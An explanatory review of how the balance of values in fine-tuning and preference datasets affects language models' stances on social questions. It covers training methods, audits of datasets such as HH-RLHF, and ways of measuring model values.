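# How the balance of values in fine-tuning data affects what language models say on social questions

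## How fine-tuning data can carry values

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly adding a likely next piece. Developers turn it into a chat assistant in two phases. During pretraining, by far the larger phase, the model learns to predict text from a huge corpus of web pages, scientific papers and computer code. Post-training covers everything after that, and "fine-tuning" can mean any step of it. In post-training, developers give the model example answers to requests, and pairs of answers with the better one marked, until its replies look the way they want. The examples and marks come from people or other language models, and they carry judgements about what makes a good answer. Many of these judgements concern accuracy or length, but others concern fairness, kindness, or which side of a political dispute deserves support.

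HH-RLHF is a collection of conversations that the AI company Anthropic released for training helpful and harmless assistants. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) sorted these conversations by the human value each one expresses, and under 2% fell in the class for justice and human or animal rights. Obi and colleagues argue that thin coverage of a value might limit a model in situations that call for it. For a model fine-tuned on HH-RLHF, one such situation could be a tenant asking whether it is fair to be evicted for complaining about mould, and what they can do. The researchers did not train a model to test this, and they grant that a numerical imbalance need not harm performance.

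There are reasons to doubt the inference. The dataset holds about 169,000 chosen conversations, so even 1.76% of them is roughly 3,000. The pretraining data probably already covered leases, courts and tenants' rights. Much of what the tenant needs is also plain information, which the dataset has plenty of. The small share could still be harmful, depending on how training turns examples into changes in the model.

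A language model's answer can express values such as empathy or fairness without the model holding them as a person would, and researchers can measure only what appears in the text. They often measure an answer's stance, meaning whether it supports, opposes or stays neutral on a position. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) do this in *Value Drifts* and warn against inferring beliefs or intentions from a model's stances.

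### From base model to assistant

Pretraining produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model, completed it with George W. Bush and then continued with governors, executive orders and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with post-training, answered in two sentences.

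Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first step from the one to the other. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts for this step when they built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Training lowers a penalty, the loss:

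$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the example answer, $D$ is the dataset, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The term $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with those weights gives the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. The logarithm of that probability is zero if the answer is certain and becomes more negative as the answer becomes less likely. $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over the dataset, and the minus sign turns the result into a penalty. The loss therefore measures how improbable the example answers are under the model, on average. An answer with a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and an answer with a probability of one in a hundred has a loss of 4.6.

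Because the loss is an average, a kind of example that makes up half the dataset affects the weights far more often than one that makes up a fiftieth. The loss doesn't measure whether the values in an answer are good or bad, so the model moves towards whatever values the answers express. Suppose a question about rent control appears a hundred times, with seventy answers in favour and thirty against. The loss is lowest when the model gives the favourable answer a probability of 0.7. A real training run may not reach that probability, and even if it does, a program that always prints the model's most likely answer would print the favourable one every time.

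### Learning from pairs of answers

A preference pair contains two answers to one prompt, one chosen and one rejected, so it can show a model what to avoid as well as what to write, whereas SFT can only show it what to write. Lambert gives the example of a person panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply tells them to practise and stop overthinking, and another begins by acknowledging that this sounds stressful. A rater who prefers the warmer reply rewards empathy, even though the conversation is not about ethics.

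The older way of using such pairs starts with a reward model, a language model that developers convert to output a single score $r(x,y)$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Developers train it using the Bradley-Terry formula, which sets the probability that a rater prefers the chosen answer $y_w$ to the rejected answer $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and maps zero to one half. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so features that add equally to both scores don't affect it.

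Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) then trains the assistant against those scores. The model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. It also subtracts from the reward $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the SFT model. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to the SFT model. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors to write answers and rank outputs. They say the procedure fits the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly these contractors and the researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

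*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which simplifies PPO. PPO needs an extra network to estimate the expected reward, which it compares with the reward each answer actually earns. GRPO instead has the model write a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If six of eight answers earn a reward of 1 and two earn 0, the average is 0.75, so training raises the probability of the six slightly and lowers the probability of the two more strongly. If all eight earn the same reward, the rewards have no effect on the model. The rewards can come from a reward model or from a fixed rule.

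Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the best solution to PPO's problem, reward minus the fee for drifting, can be written as a formula, and that one can turn the formula round to express the reward through the model's own probabilities. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that works on the pairs directly:

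$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\,\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

$\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and $g(y)$ is the gain of an answer $y$ since then, defined as the logarithm of its current probability minus the logarithm of its probability under the frozen copy. The gain is zero if the answer's probability hasn't changed and positive if the answer has become more likely. The chosen answer's lead is its gain minus the rejected answer's gain, and $\beta$ sets how much a given lead counts. The function $\sigma$ turns the lead into a probability, and the logarithm, the average and the minus sign do the same things as in SFT. The loss is high as long as the chosen answer hasn't gained more than the rejected one.

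Rafailov and colleagues also showed that each step of this training pushes up the probability of the chosen answer and pushes down that of the rejected one, more strongly for pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. If the two answers were identical, these effects would cancel and the pair would change nothing, which is why the contrast within a pair matters so much for values. The loss depends only on the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one, and Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities often fall, the rejected one further. Some of the freed probability may then go to answers that appear nowhere in the data.

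### The datasets that recur

A handful of public datasets turn up again and again in this research.

- HH-RLHF consists of pairs of conversations between a person and an assistant, one chosen and one rejected.
- WebGPT Comparisons, from OpenAI, has some 19,600 comparisons between answers to a question.
- Alpaca pairs 52,002 short instructions, themselves the work of a language model, with one answer each; a variant, Alpaca GPT-4, has answers by GPT-4.
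- WildChat holds about a million conversations with ChatGPT, which Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, collected by offering free access to people who agreed to the release of their chats.
- UltraFeedback is a preference dataset in which a language model, in place of human raters, judges the answers of other models.
- The Olmo 3 training sets, which Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released in full, cover every stage: Dolma 3 for pretraining and Dolci for post-training.

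The collections overlap. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), 302,406 of the 2.1 million examples in Olmo 3's SFT stage come from WildChat. The DPO stage has about 150,000 pairs. Most of the data in these sets has no obvious bearing on ethics. In a sample of English WildChat conversations, Zhao and colleagues found that 62% of the opening requests asked for help with writing and about 7% asked for help with code.

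### Three meanings of imbalance

The values in a dataset can be unbalanced in at least three senses, and a dataset can be unbalanced in one sense but balanced in another.

Imbalance in fine-tuning data may mean that a topic is scarce. For example, a set of 10,000 example answers might include only 100 about evictions, half siding with the tenant and half with the landlord. A model fine-tuned on this set would have little practice with evictions, but the eviction examples wouldn't push it toward either side.

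Imbalance can also mean that opinion within a topic leans one way. Suppose 5,000 of 10,000 fine-tuning answers concern evictions, and 4,500 of those defend the landlord. An audit that counts topics would show that housing is very well covered, but supervised fine-tuning would still pull the model towards siding with landlords. Adding more examples in the same proportions would not correct this.

Preference pairs can also carry a value if raters systematically choose or reject the answers that express it. For example, in a dataset of 1,000 pairs about evictions, one answer in each pair might mention the tenant's rights and the other leave them out. Half of the answers mention rights, whichever ones the raters prefer. With the same text, DPO trains the model to mention these rights if raters always choose the answers that do, and to leave them out if raters always reject those answers.

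In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey questions to which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They varied the mixture proportion, which is the share of training examples that reflect one group's opinion. At a proportion of 90%, nine in ten SFT examples give that group's answer, and GRPO rewards that group's answer as correct nine times in ten. In DPO, every pair contains both groups' answers, so the text is always evenly split between the two opinions, and the proportion only determines how often the group's answer is marked as preferred.

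In HH-RLHF, by contrast, justice and rights are scarce, but Obi and colleagues found the same share, 1.76%, among the chosen and the rejected conversations. By their count, raters neither favoured nor penalised the value overall, though preferences for and against it in individual pairs could have cancelled out. So if training on HH-RLHF does weaken a model's advice to tenants, the scarcity of this value in the data is a more likely cause than raters rejecting it.

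### What each kind of evidence can prove

In a dataset audit, researchers read or classify the examples and report what share expresses each value. A careful audit can establish what is in the data and uncover examples that nobody would want to train on. Obi and colleagues, for instance, found demeaning answers among those marked as preferred. An audit alone is the weakest evidence about behaviour because it does not measure what a model does after training.

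A correlation between fine-tuning data and behaviour does not show that the data caused the behaviour. Suppose someone compares ten released assistants and finds that those with more rights-related training data give tenants better advice. The assistants will also differ in their base models, their size and the rest of their training, and any of these could be the cause. Using the same base model helps. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned each of their base models separately on WildChat and Alpaca, so a large difference in the outcome points to the data. But the chatbot's replies average 441 tokens (words or pieces of words) in WildChat and 65 in Alpaca, and real users wrote WildChat's prompts, while a language model wrote Alpaca's. The comparison therefore shows that the choice of dataset matters, but not whether its balance of values is the reason.

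Researchers can isolate the effect of the balance by changing it and keeping everything else the same. Liu and colleagues made eleven versions of each corpus, from 0% to 100% of one group's opinion, with the same prompts and number of examples. Bhatia and colleagues used 9,453 prompts, each with one answer for a position and one against. They trained with the supportive answer marked as chosen, then trained again with the opposing answer marked as chosen. If the outcomes of such runs differ by more than chance, the change in the data caused the difference. It is uncertain how widely these results apply. Liu and colleagues' main experiments used multiple-choice questions and models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Their corpora contain only opinion questions, which may be one in fifty or fewer of the examples in a real training set. A matching experiment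 for the tenant's case would train one copy of a model on HH-RLHF as it stands and another on a version with the 3,000 or so justice conversations replaced by conversations of another kind, then compare the advice they give.

Tracing starts with something a model does and works back to the training examples behind it. This requires the training data, which most developers don't release, so open releases such as Olmo 3 are useful. Tracing can find causes that nobody thought to count. For example, a model's unsympathetic answers about tenants might come from a batch of customer-service dialogues that always take the company's side, which an audit would have filed under information seeking. A resemblance between an answer and a training example only suggests a possible cause until someone removes the suspect examples, retrains the model and sees the behaviour change.

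## What audits of fine-tuning datasets have found

The claim that fine-tuning data neglect justice and well-being comes from *Value Imprint*, the audit of HH-RLHF and two other datasets. To make a list of values to count, Obi and colleagues searched nine journals, most of them in ethics and philosophy, for the phrase "human value" in October 2023 and collected 2,361 articles. They kept 120 that discussed a value relevant to AI, assigned each article the value it dealt with most, and grouped these values into seven classes. They acknowledge that the list leans towards Western values because the journals do.

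Five researchers then read 6,501 conversations from a random sample of HH-RLHF and put each one in a single class.

| Class | What it covers | Share of the 6,501 |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | information for immediate practical use | 36.96% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | understanding and skill for the longer term | 30.75% |
| Duty and accountability | obligations such as obeying the law or keeping a confidence | 9.52% |
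| Civility and tolerance | courtesy, restraint, respect for other groups | 7.61% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | kindness and support for someone in difficulty | 6.09% |
| Well-being and peace | physical and mental health, security | 5.94% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | fairness, equality, autonomy, dignity | 3.12% |

Before the main round, all five annotators labelled the same 200 conversations. Their agreement was 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high for this kind of judgement, but the five had already done several rounds of discussion and trial labelling, so the score is mainly evidence that people who share a rulebook can apply it consistently. Outsiders might label the same conversations differently.

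Some of the classifications are surprising. A question about which branch of the military has the most personnel was classed as wisdom and knowledge. A request for the fastest way to lose ten pounds was classed as well-being, but a question about where to get a flu vaccination, which concerns health at least as much, was classed as information seeking. Obi and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation often carries several values and that picking the dominant one is subjective. Since each conversation counts only once, one classed as information seeking doesn't count towards any of the other six classes. A tenant's question about how much notice a landlord has to give would probably have been classed as information seeking too, even if the assistant's answer firmly defended tenants' rights.

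### From hand labels to whole datasets

To classify the rest of HH-RLHF, along with WebGPT Comparisons and Alpaca GPT-4, the researchers used RoBERTa, a small language model that works well for sorting texts. They trained it on four-fifths of the hand labels, tested it on the remaining fifth, and then ran it on about 410,000 texts. These included the chosen and rejected conversations from HH-RLHF, counted separately, and the questions from WebGPT Comparisons, each with the first of its two answers, regardless of which one raters preferred.

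| Dataset | Wisdom and knowledge | Information seeking | Justice and rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, chosen | 33.84% | 31.71% | 1.76% |
| HH-RLHF, rejected | 33.71% | 31.82% | 1.76% |
| WebGPT Comparisons | 78.17% | 5.67% | 0.04% |
| Alpaca GPT-4 | 66.56% | 26.45% | 0.17% |

In absolute terms, the justice class has about 90 examples in Alpaca GPT-4 and about eight in WebGPT Comparisons.

These numbers are more reliable for some classes than for others. The usual measure is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a classifier's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. RoBERTa scored above 0.8 on five classes, but only 0.629 on empathy and 0.649 on well-being, two of the classes that Obi and colleagues describe as under-represented. When people checked 500 of RoBERTa's labels, they found 84% correct.

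The classifier scored highest on justice, at 0.883, but only 203 of the hand-labelled conversations belonged to that class, so the test portion held about 40 of them. People put 3.12% of a random sample of HH-RLHF in the justice class, while the classifier put 1.76% of the whole dataset there. Sampling error would explain a difference of about 0.4 percentage points, but the gap is nearly 1.4, so the classifier probably misses a good part of the justice conversations. By the researchers' own definition, the chosen half of HH-RLHF may hold closer to 5,300 of them than 3,000.

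The figures for the other two datasets are even less reliable. The classifier was trained only on HH-RLHF's conversations, and Alpaca's short instructions look quite different. So the figures of 0.04% and 0.17% could be low partly because the classifier missed rights questions in unfamiliar wording.

### Whether the labels describe the request or the answer

The shares for chosen and rejected conversations may be nearly identical because the labels mostly describe what the user asked, and the user's words are the same on both sides of a pair. If so, the similarity doesn't show that raters were neutral about these values. Nobody has tested this inference, though several details of the method support it.

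The classifier's input was the user's and the assistant's text together, up to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 English words. Classifiers of this kind normally keep the beginning of a longer text and drop the rest. The two conversations in an HH-RLHF pair usually differ only in the assistant's last reply, so whenever the earlier turns fill the 128 tokens, the classifier gets the same input for both conversations and gives them the same label.

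The definitions of the classes also matter, because some labels depend on the user's question rather than the assistant's reply. Obi and colleagues separate information seeking from wisdom by how specific and urgent the user's need is. In one of their examples of justice, a user asks how to buy a slave and the assistant replies, "Are you sure you want to do that?" Nobody would classify that reply as justice without seeing the question. Other examples do depend on the reply, such as one where the assistant expresses respect for the law by telling a would-be robber that robbing a dentist is a crime.

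If the inference is right, the audit mostly measures which topics the conversations cover. It would then be decent evidence that few of the people who wrote HH-RLHF's prompts asked about rights, but poor evidence about how fairly or kindly the assistant answered them. Labelling the final replies on their own would be a simple way to test the inference. The answer also matters for other research that has begun to reuse the audit's labels. *Labels have Human Values* (2026), for example, relies on them to assign HH-RLHF pairs to value categories.

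### From the paper to the public

Obi and colleagues argue that a dataset with so few conversations about justice can't cover the many sides of the subject. They worry most about law enforcement and medicine. They concede that the imbalance need not harm performance, and they leave training reward models on such labels to future work. They ask users of their data to treat the labels as guides rather than absolutes.

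The lead author, Ike Obi, put the matter more strongly to the general public. In The Next Web's *Research shows AI datasets have human values blind spots* (2025), Obi wrote that the team had found an imbalance in the values "embedded in AI systems", although it had examined three datasets and no systems. Obi also wrote that the imbalance "could have significant implications" for how AI approaches complex social issues. This claim is still hedged, but Obi left out the concession about performance, and a reader could easily think that someone had measured how the systems behave. Obi did add that the companies might no longer use those versions of the datasets.

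### Counting values in the answers

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) examined the assistant's answers because they wanted to train models on answers that express particular values. They pooled HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback with PKU-SafeRLHF, a preference dataset focused on safety, and HelpSteer 2, a preference dataset with ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They used a language model, Mistral-Instruct, to list all the values it found in each answer, in its own words.

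The researchers picked 15 values by hand from the resulting list, deliberately including some undesirable ones. Each value had to have at least 500 examples and to appear in only one answer of a pair. The table gives the number of such pairs and the share of labels that people confirmed in a sample of 100 answers per value.

| Value | Pairs in which only one answer expresses it | Labels people confirmed |
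|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 66,509 | 38% |
| Honesty | 31,483 | 84% |
| Creativity | 30,779 | 73% |
| Curiosity | 15,758 | 54% |
| Fairness | 12,418 | 69% |
| Personalization | 11,598 | 82% |
| Engagement | 8,899 | 83% |
| Legality | 8,543 | 94% |
| Privacy | 6,425 | 77% |
| Open-mindedness | 5,826 | 78% |
| Humor | 5,211 | 80% |
| Justice | 3,590 | 79% |
| Discretion | 2,628 | 63% |
| Deception | 1,780 | 97% |
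| Violence | 637 | 99% |

Empathy made up only 6% of the hand labels in *Value Imprint*, but here it is the most common value, twice as frequent as the next. *Value Imprint* gave each conversation one class, whereas here a model listed every value in the answer. If a user who has just lost their job asks how to improve their CV, and the assistant says it is sorry and gives five tips, the first method would most likely label the conversation information seeking, while the second would include empathy in its list. Few conversations in HH-RLHF are mainly about someone's distress, but an assistant can express sympathy in a conversation about almost anything. The two audits also used different pools of data, although both included HH-RLHF.

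Counting values in the answers is a better way to predict what a model will learn, because SFT and DPO make those answers more or less likely. By that count, these datasets aren't short of empathy. If anything, the table understates it, because it excludes pairs in which both answers are empathetic.

Justice is rare in both counts, which makes its scarcity the better-supported finding. But Arora and colleagues' justice label is narrower than the class in *Value Imprint*, which also includes fairness and equality. Their table has 12,418 pairs for fairness alone. Fairness and justice together would have between 12,418 and 16,008, depending on how many pairs carry both labels. That is about as many as curiosity has, so part of the scarcity comes from how finely the values are divided.

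The 38% figure for empathy is low even though the test was lenient. Three people judged each answer, choosing from four candidate values that included the model's label, and Arora and colleagues counted the label as confirmed if any of the three chose it. In 62 of the 100 answers, therefore, none of them chose empathy. The researchers attribute this to empathy being a "default" value. People expect every assistant to sound sympathetic, so they only mark empathy when an answer goes further than usual. That seems plausible to a degree, and it would mean that the labels identify empathy that is present but faint. Mistral-Instruct may also label ordinary politeness as empathy.

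Empathy may not be the most common value in the data. Multiplying each value's count by the share of its labels that people confirmed lowers empathy to about 25,000 pairs, slightly behind honesty, and reduces its lead over justice from 18.5 to 1 to about 9 to 1. This correction is rough because people checked only the labels the model had given, not the values it had missed.

### What raters choose between

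Obi and colleagues took their values from philosophy journals, and Arora and colleagues chose theirs by hand. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that needs no list at all. It describes how the two answers in a preference pair differ, in four steps:

1. The researchers turn each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the content of a text, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's.
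2. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder breaks each difference down into a few features. It has 32 to draw on and uses about four per pair.
3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". Another one applies the description to 300 further pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results don't match.
4. A regression estimates how much each feature raises or lowers an answer's chance of being chosen, holding the difference in length constant.

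The first three steps show researchers which preferences a dataset can measure. If both answers in every pair are equally fair, for example, raters can't express a preference for fairness. The fourth step shows which preferences raters did express. The features only correlate with raters' choices, and across seven datasets they achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing.

For both PRISM and Community Alignment, the collectors asked people to start conversations about values with a language model, but the answers were generated differently. PRISM's answers come from 21 models and differ mainly in tone and in whether the model engages with a subject such as abortion at all. Community Alignment's come from a single model that was asked for four answers with "diverse values", and they differ in whether they mention social justice or the environment. The way developers generate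 the answers can therefore determine whether a model can learn anything about justice from a preference dataset, and counting the dataset's topics would not reveal this.

A value can also appear often in a dataset and still make raters less likely to choose an answer. About 13% of the comparisons in Community Alignment involve an answer that emphasises sustainability, and that emphasis lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 34 percentage points. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. Someone who wants a cheap hotel, for example, may not want to hear about its carbon footprint. Hostility to environmental concerns is a less likely explanation, because three-quarters of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these comparisons could learn to penalise sustainability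 in general, including in answers to questions where it matters. Adding more examples of the same kind would increase that risk.

Raters' preferences also differ between datasets. In HH-RLHF, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's chance of being preferred by 14 points. On LMArena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, refusing a request lowered it by 31. PRISM's raters disliked answers that asserted a definite opinion (down 8 points), and disliked answers that declined to give any opinion on a controversial topic even more (down 14). Developers often mix preference datasets, and Movva and colleagues warn that such opposing preferences could cancel out or affect a model in unexpected ways.

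The researchers also tested how one of these findings affected a trained model. In the LMArena pairs that showed the strongest aversion to refusals, raters had usually chosen unsafe content over a proper refusal. The researchers swapped the chosen and rejected labels in up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions of a standard test, RewardBench 2, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where random guessing would get 25%. Its scores on the rest of the test barely changed. Since only the labels changed, this is good evidence that the original labels had taught the reward model to prefer unsafe answers. However, the experiment covered only refusals, and it measured a reward model's judgements rather than an assistant's replies, so relabelling 1,000 pairs about a social question such as tenants' rights might not have an effect of the same size.

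### Larger lists and newer datasets

The most detailed count so far is in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), which covers six public preference datasets. For each pair of answers, a language model judged which one adhered better to each of 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, the document in which the company sets out how its Claude models should behave. The answers differed clearly on at least one value in 82% of the 334,610 pairs, and in 86% of the pairs in HH-RLHF.

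A dataset can be two-thirds information and knowledge by one count and 86% relevant to values by another because the 66 values include avoiding padding and admitting uncertainty, which apply to a question about flights as much as to one about rights. The 82% is best treated as an upper limit, since small labelling errors add up across 66 values. If the labelling model wrongly marked a pair as different 1% of the time, independently for each value, it would flag about half of all pairs even if none of them differed on anything.

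Liu, Bhatia and colleagues wanted 4,000 pairs for each value, with no pair used twice, and dropped 17 of the 66 values for lack of data. Some of the 17 may have fallen short because their pairs were used for similar values, and others would have met a lower threshold. Even so, a pool of a third of a million pairs had little data for about a quarter of the values they wanted to train.

Their work also breaks down a newer SFT dataset, the Tülu 3 mixture, by source. About half of it comes from collections of maths and programming exercises, and about 12% from collections that deal with harmful or otherwise inappropriate requests. These figures don't cover which values the answers express, but they illustrate a problem with using shares to measure how neglected a value is. If a developer doubles the size of a dataset by adding maths problems, the share of examples about justice halves, even though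 the number of those examples stays the same.

### How solid the raters' choices are

Problems with the ratings also affect any audit of what raters prefer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often give ratings without holding an opinion, or make one up on the spot, and that this is common for judgements about values. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from two datasets of human feedback, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of the prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistency were random noise, the averages should have stayed roughly the same.

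Even consistent raters may mean different things by the same word. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) combines a reading of open-ended responses in PRISM with statistical analysis, and finds that people who all want truthfulness define it in different and sometimes conflicting ways. A label such as "fairness" probably hides similar disagreements. Two raters who both care about fairness could still disagree about whether an answer that takes a tenant's side is fair.

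## How a model's values on social questions are measured

To find out whether training data changed a model's values, researchers have to measure the values in its answers, but they have no agreed method. Some ask the model questions from opinion polls, while others classify what it writes, study its conversations with real users or make it choose between two values. These methods can give different results for the same model.

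### Questions from opinion polls

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built a test called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. One question is how much a lack of regulation of major corporations contributes to economic inequality, with the options "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much" and "not at all". The researchers record the probability the model gives to each option. They then compare this distribution with the answers of all the Americans polled, or of one of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people over 65:

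$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W\big(D_1(q), D_2(q)\big)}{N-1}\right)$$

$Q$ is the set of questions, $D_1(q)$ and $D_2(q)$ are the two distributions for question $q$, and $N$ is the number of options, excluding refusal. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where movement is the amount of probability moved multiplied by the number of steps it moves along the options. If every respondent chose "a great deal", a model that always chose "a fair amount" would be one step away and score 0.67, and one that always chose "not at all" would be three steps away and score 0.

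The choice of score can change the conclusion. Text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, typically put over 99% of its probability on a single option. Santurkar and colleagues found that its answers resembled the most common opinions of liberals and moderates but did not reflect the disagreement within those groups. Comparing only the most common answers would have made the model look highly representative of Democrats. Liu and colleagues also use survey questions in their experiments on opinion mixtures, but they score agreement by which option the model selects.

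### Stances in free text

Few people ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire, so other researchers have the model answer open questions in its own words. Bhatia and colleagues used 550 such questions on 11 topics, adapted from prompts in PRISM. One is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" The model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. Answering yes to the immigration question counts as opposing immigration. When two of the researchers checked 100 answers, they agreed with GPT-4o's labels 92% of the time.

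Bhatia and colleagues average these probabilities over a topic and call the result the model's value on that topic. If the average for supporting immigration rises from 0.20 to 0.35 during training, they report a drift of 0.15.

In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond to requests for writing help, a common use of chatbots. They turned real requests into 3,916 templates, such as "write me a poeem about [ISSUE]", and kept the spelling mistakes. They combined each template with 212 political issues in three versions, for example "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad", which produced about 2.49 million prompts. A language model placed each reply on a five-point scale from entirely positive to entirely negative, with a separate class for refusals.

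Even with the neutral versions, at least half of each model's replies had the same rating on more than 70% of the issues, for all eight models tested. For GPT-4o-mini, that rating was positive or negative, rather than neutral, on 111 of the 212 issues. Some of this is unsurprising because the issues include domestic violence and the Holocaust, and some are worded favourably, such as "helping the homeless". But GPT-4o-mini also wrote favourably about gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, which divide Americans.

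### Values in conversations and in conflicts

Stance can only be measured on questions that have sides, and many conversations contain no such question. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues instead studied 700,000 conversations that users had with Anthropic's Claude models in one week of February 2025. They kept the 308,210 where the answer depended more on judgement than on facts, and had a Claude model name the values Claude expressed in each. For example, if a user complains that their job doesn't match their role, advice to reshape the role expresses "personal agency", while advice to learn from the mismatch expresses "professional growth".

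The analysis identified 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). Claude supported the values that users expressed in about 43% of conversations, reframed them in 6.6% and resisted them in 5.4%. Many values depended on the task. For example, "healthy boundaries" was especially common in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events.

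Information and practical help dominate both this list and the audits of fine-tuning data, but that doesn't show that the data caused the pattern in the list. People who use a chatbot for work mostly need clear and thorough answers, however its developers trained it. Two models with different users could therefore show different values even if they would answer any given question identically. Huang and colleagues also warn that a Claude model may be predisposed to find helpfulness in Claude's answers.

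How often a value appears doesn't show how much weight it has when it conflicts with another. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) used the values that Huang and colleagues had found to generate over 300,000 requests in which two values conflict. In one, a user about to present to their board asks for a paragraph saying, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. Doing as asked conflicts with what is good for the business. For each request, a language model wrote responses ranging from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), then matched the tested models' answers to this scale.

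Zhang and colleagues found systematic differences between companies across twelve models. For instance, Claude models consistently prioritised ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's models consistently prioritised efficiency. But the pattern was mixed for "social equity and justice".

Other researchers take the conflicts from theory. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) uses 12 pairs from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, such as power against universalism. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) ranks values by winning rate, which is the share of dilemmas between two values in which the model favours the first. If fairness and loyalty conflict in 200 dilemmas and the model favours fairness in 130, fairness has a winning rate of 0.65 against loyalty.

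Every win for one value is a loss for another, so if training makes a model favour honesty more often, other values have to fall in the ranking, even if the data contained no arguments against them. A general habit, such as refusing requests, can also shift several values in the ranking at once.

### How format, length and wording change the result

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested ten models on the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, which offers four degrees of agreement and no neutral option. When the models weren't told to pick one of the four, all of them gave some invalid answers, and four gave no valid ones. To avoid this, most earlier researchers had forced models to choose.

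The team then had GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B respond in free text, still instructing them to take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement, so the switches may reflect a tendency to agree with questionnaires, or to argue against statements in essays, more than any political view. Small changes of wording could also reverse an answer, as when GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view".

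*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) still uses the same multiple-choice test because a fixed format makes large comparisons consistent and practical. The paper limits its conclusions to that setting. The test is reasonable for comparing models with each other, but its results are weak evidence of what a model will tell users.

The length of an answer also matters. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, gave small models everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food without asking. In the short version, the model picked one of two actions, and the researchers used its choices to infer which values it preferred. In the long version, it wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those for the values it preferred most. The two sets of preferences correlated only weakly.

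Part of that gap could come from comparing two different measures, choices and the order of arguments. Comparing long answers with each other avoids this problem, because only the number of arguments changes. Preferences from answers with 10 and 20 arguments matched each other better than either matched preferences from answers with 5. Fine-tuned models were somewhat more consistent than base models between short and long answers, but not reliably so between long answers of different lengths.

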